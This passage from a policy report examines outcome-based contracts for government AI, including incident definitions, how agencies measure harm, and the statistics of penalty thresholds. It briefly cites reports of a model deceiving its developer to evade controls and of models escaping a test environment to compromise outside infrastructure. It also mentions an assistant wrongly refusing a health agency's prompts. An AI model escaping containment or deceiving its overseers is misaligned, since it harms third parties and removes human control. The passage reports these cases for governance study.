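Finally, the agency has to be able to stop using the system. If the benefits agency dismisses its caseworkers and later suspends the system, about 8,300 applications will pile up every month. A vendor that knows this can ask the agency to waive a penalty in return for keeping the service running. Under Memorandum M-25-21, agencies must also discontinue a high-impact AI use that does not meet the memorandum's minimum practices, and an agency with no fallback cannot easily do so.

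Even a large buyer with other suppliers can take months to leave one of them. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered the removal of Claude, Anthropic's model, within 180 days, with a deadline of 2 September. Constantin (2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*) reported that the Pentagon had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work elsewhere by 10 September. Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) reported that the rest would follow within weeks.

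| Question | The benefits agency's answer | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Will the harm show up before the contract ends? | Mostly, if reviewers reopen a sample of refusals every month | Test the system before award on old cases with known answers |
| Does the vendor control enough of it? | Partly, since officials sign the refusals | Require specific safeguards and pay a flat fee for them |
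| Are there enough cases? | Probably, over a full year | Share a contract with other agencies, or roll out in stages |
| Can the agency audit the results? | Yes, once it has reviewers and access to records | Hire an outside auditor, or do not buy |
| Can it stop using the system? | Only while it keeps enough caseworkers | Give the system a limited share of cases, or do not buy |

An agency can still buy a system that fails one of the first three tests, though each alternative to an outcome fee has a weakness. Testing the system before award is cheap, but the vendor may update it a month later. A required safeguard, such as a human check on every refusal, is easy to verify from a log, but the agency pays for the check whether or not the reviewer is attentive.

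Staged rollout itself gives the vendor an incentive to earn a good review. Suppose the benefits agency starts with 10,000 applications at $100 each and expands to all 100,000 only after a good review. The vendor's annual revenue would rise from $1 million to $10 million, an increase much larger than most incident fees. The prospect of expansion also gives the vendor a strong reason to hide problems during the first stage. Because the limit would allow only one serious incident in that stage, a clean record could easily be luck.

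If a system helps decide who receives benefits, an agency that fails either of the last two tests has a reason not to buy it at all. A flat fee would still leave the agency unable to find serious errors or unable to escape them.

### Whether agencies have the skill and the data

An agency may pass these tests on paper and still lack the people to run the contract. Finkenstadt and Cummins (2026), in *Outcome-Based Contracting in U.S. Government*, a report with the IBM Center for The Business of Government, name five conditions for success and warn that an outcome-based contract will struggle if any of them is missing:

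- **Requirements:** the agency can define the outcome.
- **Data:** it has enough data to hold the vendor accountable.
- **Trust:** each side can rely on the other to do its part.
- **Governance:** the two sides have a way to settle questions that the contract's terms leave open.
- **Oversight:** the agency can supervise the vendor and still leave it room to innovate.

Finkenstadt and Cummins rely mainly on the judgement of experienced buyers. They reviewed the literature, ran focus groups with 34 senior procurement leaders in July 2025, surveyed federal acquisition staff that autumn, and took their findings to a roundtable of 62 executives in February 2026. They drew the five headings partly from the early focus groups and then used those headings to guide the survey and the roundtable, so the later stages were more likely to refine the list than to overturn it. They acknowledge that the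 participants do not represent the whole government and that there is still too little data on how these contracts perform to draw firm conclusions.

The list is a sensible checklist, but it leaves out the number of cases and the agency's ability to leave the contract. Both matter more for rare and serious harms to the public than for engine upkeep, where failures are common enough to count.

Finkenstadt and Cummins also cite a survey by Böhm and colleagues of 259 buyers and sellers of industrial services. It compared contracts that pay for availability, meaning that a system stays in working order, with contracts that pay for economic results such as savings. Sellers saw more risk in contracts that pay for economic results when the product was new, and buyers saw more benefit in them when technology was changing fast. An AI screening system is a new product in a fast-changing field, so these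 findings suggest that its vendor would see more risk in such a contract and the agency would see more benefit. The survey measured what people expected, however, rather than how the contracts turned out. An incident limit is closer to an availability target than to a share of savings, so it is the safer choice for a vendor still learning how its product behaves.

Finkenstadt and Cummins think the main barrier is the agencies' own capability. They found that contracting staff tend to fall back on rigid terms and that few know how to run a joint review of results. In a related finding, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in January 2026 that the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. An agency that does not record what went wrong in its last AI contract will find it hard to set a realistic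 baseline for the next one.

Using AI to make up for missing auditors is also risky. Finkenstadt and Cummins cite procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman's warning that overworked officials tend to accept an AI tool's output without checking it. She also describes "nested opacity", where a tool is technically hard to understand and its licence also forbids the buyer from examining it. If the benefits agency's auditors relied on such a tool to count wrongful refusals, neither side could check the number that set the vendor's pay. The agency would need a contractual right to see how the tool applies the definition of an incident, and to overrule the tool.

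Finkenstadt and Cummins suggest building skill at low risk by writing two tracks into a contract's option periods, which are extra years that the agency can choose to buy. Each year, the agency and vendor would agree whether the next one runs on ordinary or outcome terms. But a vendor would prefer the flat fee after a year with many incidents, and because it must agree to the terms, the outcome terms would tend to apply only when it expected to earn the payments. The agency could reserve the choice for itself, though bidders would probably charge for that.

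Appropriations law may also limit how far payment can depend on results, as Finkenstadt and Cummins note. If the benefits agency offers $9.5 million plus up to $1 million for good results, it must be able to pay $10.5 million, and it may lose whatever it does not spend.

### Who needs the deal more

A vendor also has to be willing to sign an outcome-based contract. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) finds significant growth in the US government's AI contracts. An earlier Brookings analysis put their potential value at about $4.6 billion by August 2023, with around 95 percent of it at the Defense Department. In mid-2025 the Pentagon made awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

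Although these sums are large for the agencies, they are small for the developers. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, according to news reports, so a $200 million award would be about 1.5 percent of it, and the benefits agency's $10 million would be less than 0.1 percent. The agency has more influence over its integrator, for which $10 million may be a major account, but the integrator usually has little influence over the developer.

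Developers have also offered governments prices so low that agencies have almost nothing to withhold. In August 2025 GSA announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each provide their assistants to federal agencies for $1. Google followed at 47 cents an agency. Sellers benefit because staff learn the product and agencies build their work around it before anyone negotiates the full price.

An agency that withheld a fifth of a $1 fee would hold 20 cents. If the GSA clause applied to a $1 order, the vendor would owe at most 25 cents toward decommissioning. Low prices also reduce scrutiny, because many procurement controls apply only above a certain contract value.

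An agency that gets a model almost free can still tie other payments to outcomes. It needs an integrator to connect the system to case records and maintain it, and the integrator's fee can depend on the incident rate. The agency can also settle the renewal price before the cheap first year begins, because after a year of use it will find it harder to leave and the vendor can ask for more. For example, the second year might cost $10 million, with $1 million of it payable only if reviewers found no more than ten serious incidents in the first. A vendor with a bad first year might still decline to renew, and would then lose only the future business.

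Vendors resist even terms that put little money at risk. GSA received more than 75 comments on the June 2026 draft of its AI clause (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule, calling it irrational to make a platform provider answer for models it does not control. Nvidia warned that the draft would shut out publishers of open models, who never see government data. The final clause largely meets that objection. Some companies warned that they might sell to the government through routes other than GSA.

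The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) makes the integrators' case in the most detail. The coalition says that most contractors use or integrate someone else's model and cannot guarantee its neutrality, stop the developer's staff from reading content, or force the developer to disclose how the model works. It asked GSA to excuse a contractor whenever the developer's refusal to cooperate caused the breach.

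Palantir and Nvidia each have a fair point about their own position, but if GSA accepted both arguments in full, no company would be responsible for how a model behaves inside a government product, and the agency and the people it serves would bear the loss. The objection also applies less to an incident fee than to the duties in the clause. An integrator cannot certify how a developer trained a model, but it chooses the model, sets the threshold for human review, and decides how much to test each update. A fee tied to wrongful refusals rewards better choices on all three.

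Agencies have more bargaining power when they buy together. The $1 offers that GSA announced suggest that developers value government customers for more than the immediate revenue. Joint buying also increases the number of cases, since 50 county offices with 2,000 applications each have 100,000 between them. But a single flaw then affects every office at once, and all of them have to find a replacement at the same time.

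A vendor's reputation with other buyers may matter more to it than the fee. Finkenstadt and Cummins cite research in which over 630 defence procurement professionals chose between hypothetical offers. The professionals would pay up to 41 percent more for an offer with a high-confidence quality rating than for one with a low-confidence rating, and would nearly always buy nothing rather than accept the low-rated offer. If real buyers behave similarly, a published record of wrongful refusals could cost a vendor far more than one agency's penalty. That depends on honest and timely ratings, but GAO has repeatedly found contractors' performance records to be late, incomplete and inconsistent.

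### When the buyer wants fewer safeguards

All of this assumes that the agency wants a safer system than the vendor would otherwise supply. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted the company to remove limits that the company considered necessary for safety.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

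In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and the next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

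The department argues that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide which lawful military operations go ahead. In a memorandum justifying the label, Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed to Anthropic's ability to change the model's guardrails. He also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which Anthropic suggested was a misunderstanding. Joel Thayer makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He writes that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty.

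Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Two courts have each ruled on a separate designation of Anthropic as a risk. On 27 August 2026 the California court set one aside because the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it due process. The court accepted, however, that the department could choose any vendor it liked. It also noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

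On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one, under a broader 2018 law on supply chain security. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news account of the opinion, the majority held that the law covers a company that can manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever its motive. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using an old one forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at subversive and deceptive acts, and warned that any replacement vendor would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

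On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court takes the case, the second designation stays in place.

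Similar wording reached civilian purchasing through GSA's draft AI clause, which would have let agencies use a vendor's system for "any lawful government purpose". Agencies have reason to want this, since a vendor can change its usage policy mid-contract and leave them without a service they depend on. The argument against it is that a usage limit often covers a use that the vendor has not tested or does not trust its product to handle. The final clause overrides a vendor's standard terms, so a limit that appears only in those terms may not hold if the clause or the order gives the agency a right to that use. A vendor that wants to keep the limit should negotiate it into the order.

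Outcome payments can add to this pressure, because the agency chooses which outcomes to pay for. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Under a fee for completed tasks, each refusal would have counted as a failure, which may have been fair in that case. But the same fee would also reward a vendor for removing a refusal that protects the public. An agency that pays for completed tasks should also deduct payment when the system completes a task it should have refused.

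An outcome-based contract depends on the vendor adjusting the system after signing, and a vendor that tightens a safeguard to reduce incidents will sometimes block a task that used to work. Under the appeals court majority's reading of the 2018 law, an agency could argue that this power to block tasks is a supply chain risk. A vendor could reduce that danger by listing in the contract the safeguards it may tighten, how much notice it will give, and who at the agency approves the change.

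## Defining the outcomes and incidents to be measured

Before an agency can cut a vendor's fee over serious incidents, both sides need a definition of those incidents that would give them the same count from the same records. The contract has to specify the event, how severe it must be, what to divide the count by, the time window, which records to use, who does the counting, and how to settle disagreements. New York City's contract for a gunshot detector specified most of these, but a high score under it gave the city very little information about whether the alerts were correct.

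### A target that left out false alarms

The ShotSpotter system picks up possible gunfire through more than 2,000 sensors across New York City. Software classifies each sound, the company's staff review it, and if they judge it to be a gunshot they alert the city's police department (NYPD). The department paid $45.4 million for the service between August 2014 and June 2023. When it renewed the contract in 2021, it added a requirement that the system detect 90 percent of outdoor, unsilenced gunfire in the areas it covered and place each shot within 25 metres of its actual location. If the company fell short in a borough for two months of a quarter, it owed a credit of two weeks' fees for that borough, about 4 percent of the borough's annual fees.

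The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024) gives the formula behind the target:

score = alerts / (alerts + shootings missed + shootings dismissed as other noise)

The formula does not account for distance or false alarms. An alert set off by fireworks raises the score as much as one set off by a gun. In July 2022 the company sent 95 alerts in Manhattan, missed 7 shootings and wrongly dismissed 11, which gave it a score of 84 percent. Sending 67 more alerts, even if all were false, would have raised the score to 90 percent. The contract gave the company no financial reason to avoid false alarms, though the audit does not show that it padded its alerts, and the company's staff dismiss most of the sounds that the sensors pick up.

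In the months the auditors sampled, police confirmed between 8 and 20 percent of alerts as shootings. From January to June 2023, the confirmed share never exceeded 13 percent, while the contract score was above 90 percent in all five boroughs. In June, officers answered 940 alerts, confirmed 122, found 47 to be unfounded, and could not confirm or rule out the other 771. They spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm.

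The NYPD objects that the confirmed share counts only evidence that officers found at the scene, and that some alerts turn out later to be real. The objection is fair, and on the June figures the false share could be anywhere from 5 to 87 percent. Nobody can narrow that range because the department does not record later confirmations. A contract therefore needs a rule for cases that stay undecided. The city could, for example, reopen a random sample of them after 60 days and apply the result to the rest.

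The count of missed shootings was probably too low as well. The company learned of a missed shooting only if the NYPD found out about it through a 911 call or a patrol. Of the 122 shootings confirmed in June 2023, 33 had no 911 call. If people report missed shootings to 911 at a similar rate, up to a quarter of them may have been left out of the formula.

The company that makes ShotSpotter told Smart Cities Dive that the audit focused on the wrong metrics. The NYPD says the system's value is largely in reaching victims sooner, but the contract did not measure that. The auditors found that officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute 38 seconds faster than 911 reports of outdoor shots. The department says the true gain is larger because witnesses hesitate before calling. In February 2025 the Comptroller returned the contract's renewal, but *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter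 Contract Renewal* (2025) attributes this to procedural flaws and says the audit played no part.

The benefits agency, by contrast, worries mainly about wrongful refusals, which are the screening system's false alarms. If the contract cuts the vendor's pay only for those, the vendor can avoid most deductions by approving almost everyone, and the agency will pay people who don't qualify. The contract also needs a limit on wrongful approvals.

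US food benefits (SNAP) are an example of a one-sided measure being used in public finance. According to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will have to cover 5 to 15 percent of benefit costs, in most cases from as early as October 2027. Fox 5 New York reports that the rate includes both overpayments and underpayments, and that states re-check about 50,000 household files a year, about half of which USDA then reviews again. Wrongful refusals are measured separately. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report*, for instance, lists a "negative error rate" with a 1 percent goal. Because the new charge depends on the payment error rate, a state struggling to get below 6 percent has little financial reason to look for people it wrongly turned away.

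### Definitions already in use

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. Near misses are hazards under these definitions, but the benefits agency's contract counts them as incidents, though not serious ones. Either usage works if the contract states it.

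The OECD definition covers a "series of events", so several small incidents can add up to a serious one. That wording is worth copying, because ten wrong letters to the same family can do more damage than one. The OECD leaves each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means, so a contract has to define it.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

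- a death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the third of these narrowly, as covering only large-scale interference with rights. Under that interpretation, a fault that turned away everyone from certain neighbourhoods would probably count, but refusing one eligible family probably would not, however long the family went without money.

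The guidance is more useful for deciding what caused a harm. Under its test, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the incident. Indirect causes also count, such as when a tool misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result. A benefits contract can use both rules to respond to a vendor that blames the official who signed a refusal.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the Act's definition are vague or undefined and that industry has criticised them heavily. Vague terms do less damage in a reporting rule, where a doubtful case only means the company files a form, than in a contract with a financial penalty for each incident, where both sides will dispute any unclear wording.

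For AI agents, a better model is the definition of "critical safety incidents" in SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models. New York has adopted the same definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) explains that the definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Such an incident counts even if nobody is hurt, and a contract can likewise count an agent's unauthorised act as soon as it happens.

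Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. A contract cannot leave that open. Suppose a bad update makes the benefits system wrongly refuse 40 families in a weekend. Counted by fault, the vendor has used one of its ten permitted incidents, but counted by family, it has used four years' worth. Counting by family is closer to the harm, and it gives the vendor a reason to catch a bad update quickly. The agency can still record the shared cause and use it to decide how urgently to act:

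| Level | What happens at the benefits agency | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | A reviewer stops a wrongful refusal before the letter goes out | Records it, with no effect on pay |
| Ordinary | A wrongful refusal goes out but does less harm than a serious one | Estimates the rate from random re-checks |
| Serious | A wrongful refusal leaves a household without income for 30 days | Counts it against the limit of one per 10,000 applications |
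| Critical | One fault causes ten or more serious incidents | Counts each household and suspends the system |

The line between ordinary and serious incidents matters because wrongful refusals are common. *Workers Denied* (2025), a brief by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, reports that 9 to 19 percent of US unemployment insurance denials over the past ten years were improper. If the benefits agency refuses 30,000 applications a year and 9 percent of those refusals are improper, it makes 2,700 wrongful refusals. A limit of ten serious incidents would be unrealistic if every one of them counted. Before signing, the agency should apply its draft definition to last year's files. If the old process would have produced 400 serious incidents, either the definition is too broad or the limit would require a fortyfold improvement.

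### What to divide by

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use self-driving cars to show why a raw count of incidents is not enough to measure safety. US regulators collect crash reports, but a company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to crash. The count reflects the fleet's size and where it operates, as well as how safely it drives.

An agency should calculate incident rates using a denominator that the vendor cannot inflate. Suppose the benefits contract measured serious incidents per refusal. Ten incidents in 30,000 refusals would be a rate of 3.3 per 10,000. If the vendor then made the system stricter, so that it refused 60,000 people and caused 15 serious incidents, the rate would fall to 2.5 even though five more families had been harmed. If the contract instead measured incidents per application, and the agency received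 100,000 applications in both cases, the rate would correctly rise from 1 to 1.5 per 10,000.

Even a sound denominator can combine cases with very different risks. Hospitals usually report patient falls per 1,000 days of occupied beds. *Exposure-Normalized Bed and Chair Fall Rates via Continuous AI Monitoring* (2026) used monitoring software to estimate how long patients spent in chairs and in bed. It found 17.8 falls per 1,000 hours in a chair and 4.3 per 1,000 hours in bed. The size of this difference is uncertain because there were few chair falls, but the usual rate would hide it entirely by counting chair and bed falls together.

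The same could happen with benefits. Say 30,000 of the 100,000 applicants have irregular earnings and account for nine of the ten serious incidents. If the number of applicants with irregular earnings doubled the next year and the vendor did equally good work, it would have about 19 incidents and breach the limit. Separate limits for the two groups would avoid this, but each would cover so few incidents that chance would have more effect on whether the vendor met it.

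Splitting the figures also shows whom the errors affect. Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defenders' office, analysed NYPD data and found that largely false ShotSpotter alerts sent armed officers to Black and Latine neighbourhoods far more often than to mainly white ones. This may be partly because the city generally put the sensors in areas with many shootings, as the Comptroller's auditors found. An overall score would not show this pattern.

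### Which records catch which errors

No single record of errors is complete.

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random re-checks | Wrong decisions, whether or not anyone objects | Very rare events, and errors that the file does not reveal |
| Reversals on appeal | Errors that someone had the time and confidence to fight | People who never appeal, and recent decisions |
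| Complaints | Harms that nobody thought to list, such as confusing letters | People who don't know that something went wrong |
| Outages | Time when the system is down | Wrong answers from a system that is running |
| Near misses | Weak safeguards, before anyone is hurt | Errors that nobody intercepts |
| Agent actions outside permission | Unauthorised acts, harmful or not | Harm that an agent does within its permissions |

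Random re-checks are the best basis for pay in most cases, and US unemployment insurance already uses them. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) describes how each state draws a random sample of paid and denied claims every week for independent state investigators to audit. Each state must sample at least 150 denials of each of three types a year.

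The department publishes two rates of improper denials. The adjusted rate leaves out mistakes that the state corrected, or that an appeal reversed, before the investigators finished. A contract should use the unadjusted rate to judge the vendor, because the system still made the mistakes that agency staff caught. The adjusted rate better indicates how many people are still waiting for money.

A random sample of a few hundred refusals will seldom include an event that happens once in 10,000 applications. For serious incidents, the agency can instead re-check every refusal in the group where they occur, meaning households whose files show no other income. If there are 2,000 of these a year and each takes an hour, the work would take about one full-time reviewer. Prompt checks would also get some families paid within 30 days, which would lower the vendor's count of serious incidents even if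 its system had not improved. This is one more reason to track ordinary wrongful refusals too.

**Appeals** are easy to count, but they leave out most people who are refused. Allsup (2026), a firm that represents disability claimants, reports that about six in ten applicants whom Social Security turns down for disability insurance do not appeal. Allsup earns money from appeals, but it takes the figure from Social Security Administration workload data. If the same held at the benefits agency, 100 wrongful refusals would lead to 40 appeals, and if three-quarters of those succeeded, to 30 reversals. Some reversals also don't reflect errors by the system, because the applicant brought new evidence. The latest figures are the least complete because many people still have time to file, and the Social Security Administration's *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program* (2026) warns that its recent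 appeal counts may be too low for this reason.

Complaints rise when a newspaper covers the system, even if the system has not changed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that raw incident counts combine how readily people report, how much the system is used, and how much harm each use causes. Complaints are therefore a poor basis for a fee but a good source of cases to investigate, especially for harms the contract's definition does not cover.

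Contracts for software services often set a target for outages. Even for outages, which seem the easiest incidents to measure, the vendor's own monitors may not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

A benefits contract should require the vendor to report near misses but not charge it for them, since a charge would give it a reason not to report them. This would follow the practice in aviation, where international rules require investigators to look into near misses on a no-blame principle, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes. The paper adds that banks use near misses to manage risk under the Basel II rules.

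**Agent actions outside permission** matter more as agencies let AI systems act rather than just advise. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In government, a benefits agent might be allowed to read files and draft letters but not to change a payment record. If the contract lists the permissions exactly and the logs are complete, nobody has to argue about whether a change to that record was an incident.

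### Who keeps the records and who counts

All of these measures depend on records, and the vendor often holds the best ones. Lin and colleagues note that an AI system's operator usually has the fullest data on its use and failures, along with an interest in the result. They conclude that outsiders need to see how the operator produced its figures, not that the figures are worthless. The benefits agency can go further and have the vendor copy its logs every day to storage that the agency controls.

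In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026), Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues suggest that logs should record inputs, outputs, reasons, the model version, and which person or component took each action. For a case-handling system, their example clause requires a log of both the AI's recommendation and the final decision. The proposal is conceptual and they have not tested it, but the reasoning is sound, because without both entries nobody can tell whether the system or the official made the error. Few contracts seem to go this far. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI to Ensure Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Use* (2026) analysed state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that only 2.4 percent of provisions dealt with fairness and accountability.

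*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that databases typically record AI incidents by report date, which can be days or months after the event. If a contract did the same, a vendor could be penalized for last year's mistakes in a year when it did well. It is better to assign each incident to the date of the decision and keep the count open long enough to include late discoveries.

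The count also needs a closing date. For the year that ended in June 2025, the Labor Department used only cases that states had finished by 21 November. It then sent each state its results, gave it until 12 December to report discrepancies, and aimed to resolve them by 19 December. States could not reopen cases until they had checked the figures. A contract needs a similar timetable and, because the vendor has money at stake, an outsider to settle any disputes the two sides cannot resolve.

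### The benefits agency's definition

The agency's contract could define a serious incident as an event that meets all four tests at the top of this table. The other rows contain the rules for how reviewers count these incidents.

| Term | Contract wording |
|---|---|
| Event | The system refuses an application, or recommends a refusal that an official then issues. |
| Error | The household qualified on the evidence that the agency held, or would have held if the system had made every request for documents that agency rules require. |
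| Harm | For at least 30 days after the refusal, the agency had not decided to pay, and the household received no more than $200 from other sources. |
| Link | Without the system's output, the agency would probably have approved the application on time. If the vendor cannot produce the log, the reviewers presume this link. |
| Unit | Each household is one incident, even if one fault harms several households. |
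| Denominator | All applications received in the contract year, including withdrawn ones. Repeat applications from one household within 90 days count once. |
| Time window | An incident belongs to the year of the refusal. The agency can add it until 180 days after that year ends. |
| Records | The agency's case and payment files, and the system logs in the agency's storage. |
| Who counts | Agency reviewers who had no part in the original decision. |
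| Disputes | The vendor has 15 working days to object, with evidence. A reviewer whom both sides chose before signing decides within 30 days. The decision is final for payment but does not affect the applicant's rights. |

A separate clause would limit wrongful approvals, which the agency would estimate from a random sample of approved files.

In one borderline case, the system reads a father's one-off payment of $2,400, his only income, as a monthly wage and refuses him. A reviewer spots the mistake on day 24 and the agency decides that day to pay him, but the money does not arrive until day 33. He has gone more than a month without income, yet this counts as an ordinary wrongful refusal rather than a serious incident, because the clock stopped when the agency decided to pay. This seems hard on the family, but if the clock ran until the money arrived, the agency could create serious incidents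 by paying slowly. The agency should track its own payment delays separately.

In another case, a mother leaves out her rent statement. Agency rules require the system to ask for it once, but the system refuses her without asking. She would have qualified, she has no other income, and she never appeals. A legal aid clinic complains on her behalf four months later, after the contract year has ended. This is a serious incident despite the vendor's objection that nobody could have known from her file that she was eligible, because the error test includes documents that the system should have requested. It counts toward the year of the refusal. It would not count if the system had asked and she had not replied, or if the log showed that the system had drafted the request and the agency's mailroom had failed to send it.

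## How many cases are needed to judge an incident rate

Even if reviewers apply the benefits agency's definition perfectly, their count of serious incidents will vary from year to year by chance. A system that handles 100,000 applications a year and averages one serious incident per 10,000 will average ten a year, but it might cause six one year and 14 the next with no change in the vendor's work.

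The Poisson distribution describes this kind of luck. It applies when there are many cases and each has the same small chance of an incident, independent of the others. If λ is the number of incidents to expect on average, the chance of seeing exactly k is

P(k) = λᵏ · e^(−λ) / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. If the agency expects ten incidents a year (λ = 10), the chance of exactly ten is about 13 percent, and the count falls between 4 and 16 in about 96 percent of years. The count typically differs from the average by about the square root of λ, which is 32 percent of the average when λ is 10 and 10 percent when λ is 100.

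### Choosing the number that triggers a penalty

Suppose the agency wants to tell a good vendor, whose true rate is exactly the limit of one per 10,000, from a bad vendor, whose true rate is twice that. If the agency penalises any annual count above ten, the good vendor would be penalised in 42 percent of years. A vendor would need a true rate of about six incidents a year to reduce that risk to 5 percent, so the rule requires a much safer system than the contract describes. A higher trigger is fairer to the good vendor, but the bad vendor would avoid the penalty more often.

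| Applications judged | Good vendor expects | Bad vendor expects | Penalty starts at | Good vendor penalised | Bad vendor escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2% | 86% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 5% | 16% |
| 200,000 | 20 | 40 | 29 | 3% | 3% |

With 100,000 applications, a trigger of 16 incidents works tolerably well against a vendor whose incident rate is twice the limit, but a vendor 50 percent over the limit would escape penalty 57 percent of the time. With 10,000 applications, no trigger works. Lowering the trigger from four incidents to three would penalise the good vendor 8 percent of the time, and the vendor at twice the limit would still escape 68 percent of the time.

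Defence buyers have faced this trade-off for decades when they test whether equipment breaks down too often. They call the chance of failing good equipment the producer's risk and the chance of accepting bad equipment the consumer's risk. Test planners choose a ratio between the performance they hope for and the worst they will accept, usually between 1.5 and 3 and often 2, according to guidance from Britain's Safety and Reliability Society. A larger ratio shortens the test. A presentation published by NDIA, the US defence industry's association, warns that many programmes set the consumer's risk and the test length separately, which leaves suppliers with an unacceptable producer's risk. One programme had only a 25 percent chance of passing its test.

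The table also assumes that incidents are independent. The benefits agency's often won't be, because one fault can harm several families and the contract counts each family as an incident. Suppose each fault harms five families. The good vendor still averages ten incidents a year, but they come from an average of two faults. It would reach 16 incidents in 14 percent of years, and the bad vendor would stay below 16 in 43 percent. The agency should check past records for this clustering before it relies on a Poisson table.

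When a payment jumps at a threshold, a small measurement error can also be expensive. The federal charge on states for SNAP payment errors has this problem even though such errors are common. According to the Better Government Lab, a research group, a state pays 5 percent of benefits if its error rate is above 6 percent, 10 percent if it is above 8 and 15 percent if it is above 10. Brookings' *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* finds that the 95 percent confidence intervals around the sampled rates are wider than most of these brackets. A state that issues $1 billion in benefits would owe $50 million more with a measured rate of 8.1 percent than with one of 7.9 percent. APHSA's *Special Statement Fiscal Year 2025 SNAP Payment Error Rates*, from the association of state human services agencies, counts 36 states that may have to start paying in fiscal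 year 2028.

### What a clean record proves

A vendor with no incidents so far may still have a high true incident rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when reports of operations with zero complications were becoming common. They recommend estimating the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate as 3/n when no adverse event has occurred in n cases and n is above 30.

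The 3 comes from the Poisson formula, in which the chance of no incidents is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of incidents. That chance falls to 5 percent when λ is about 3, so if the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would be less than 5 percent likely. To support a claim of no more than one incident per 10,000 applications, the benefits agency would need 30,000 clean applications, or about 16 weeks of work. One incident raises the requirement to about 47,000 applications, and two raise it to about 63,000.

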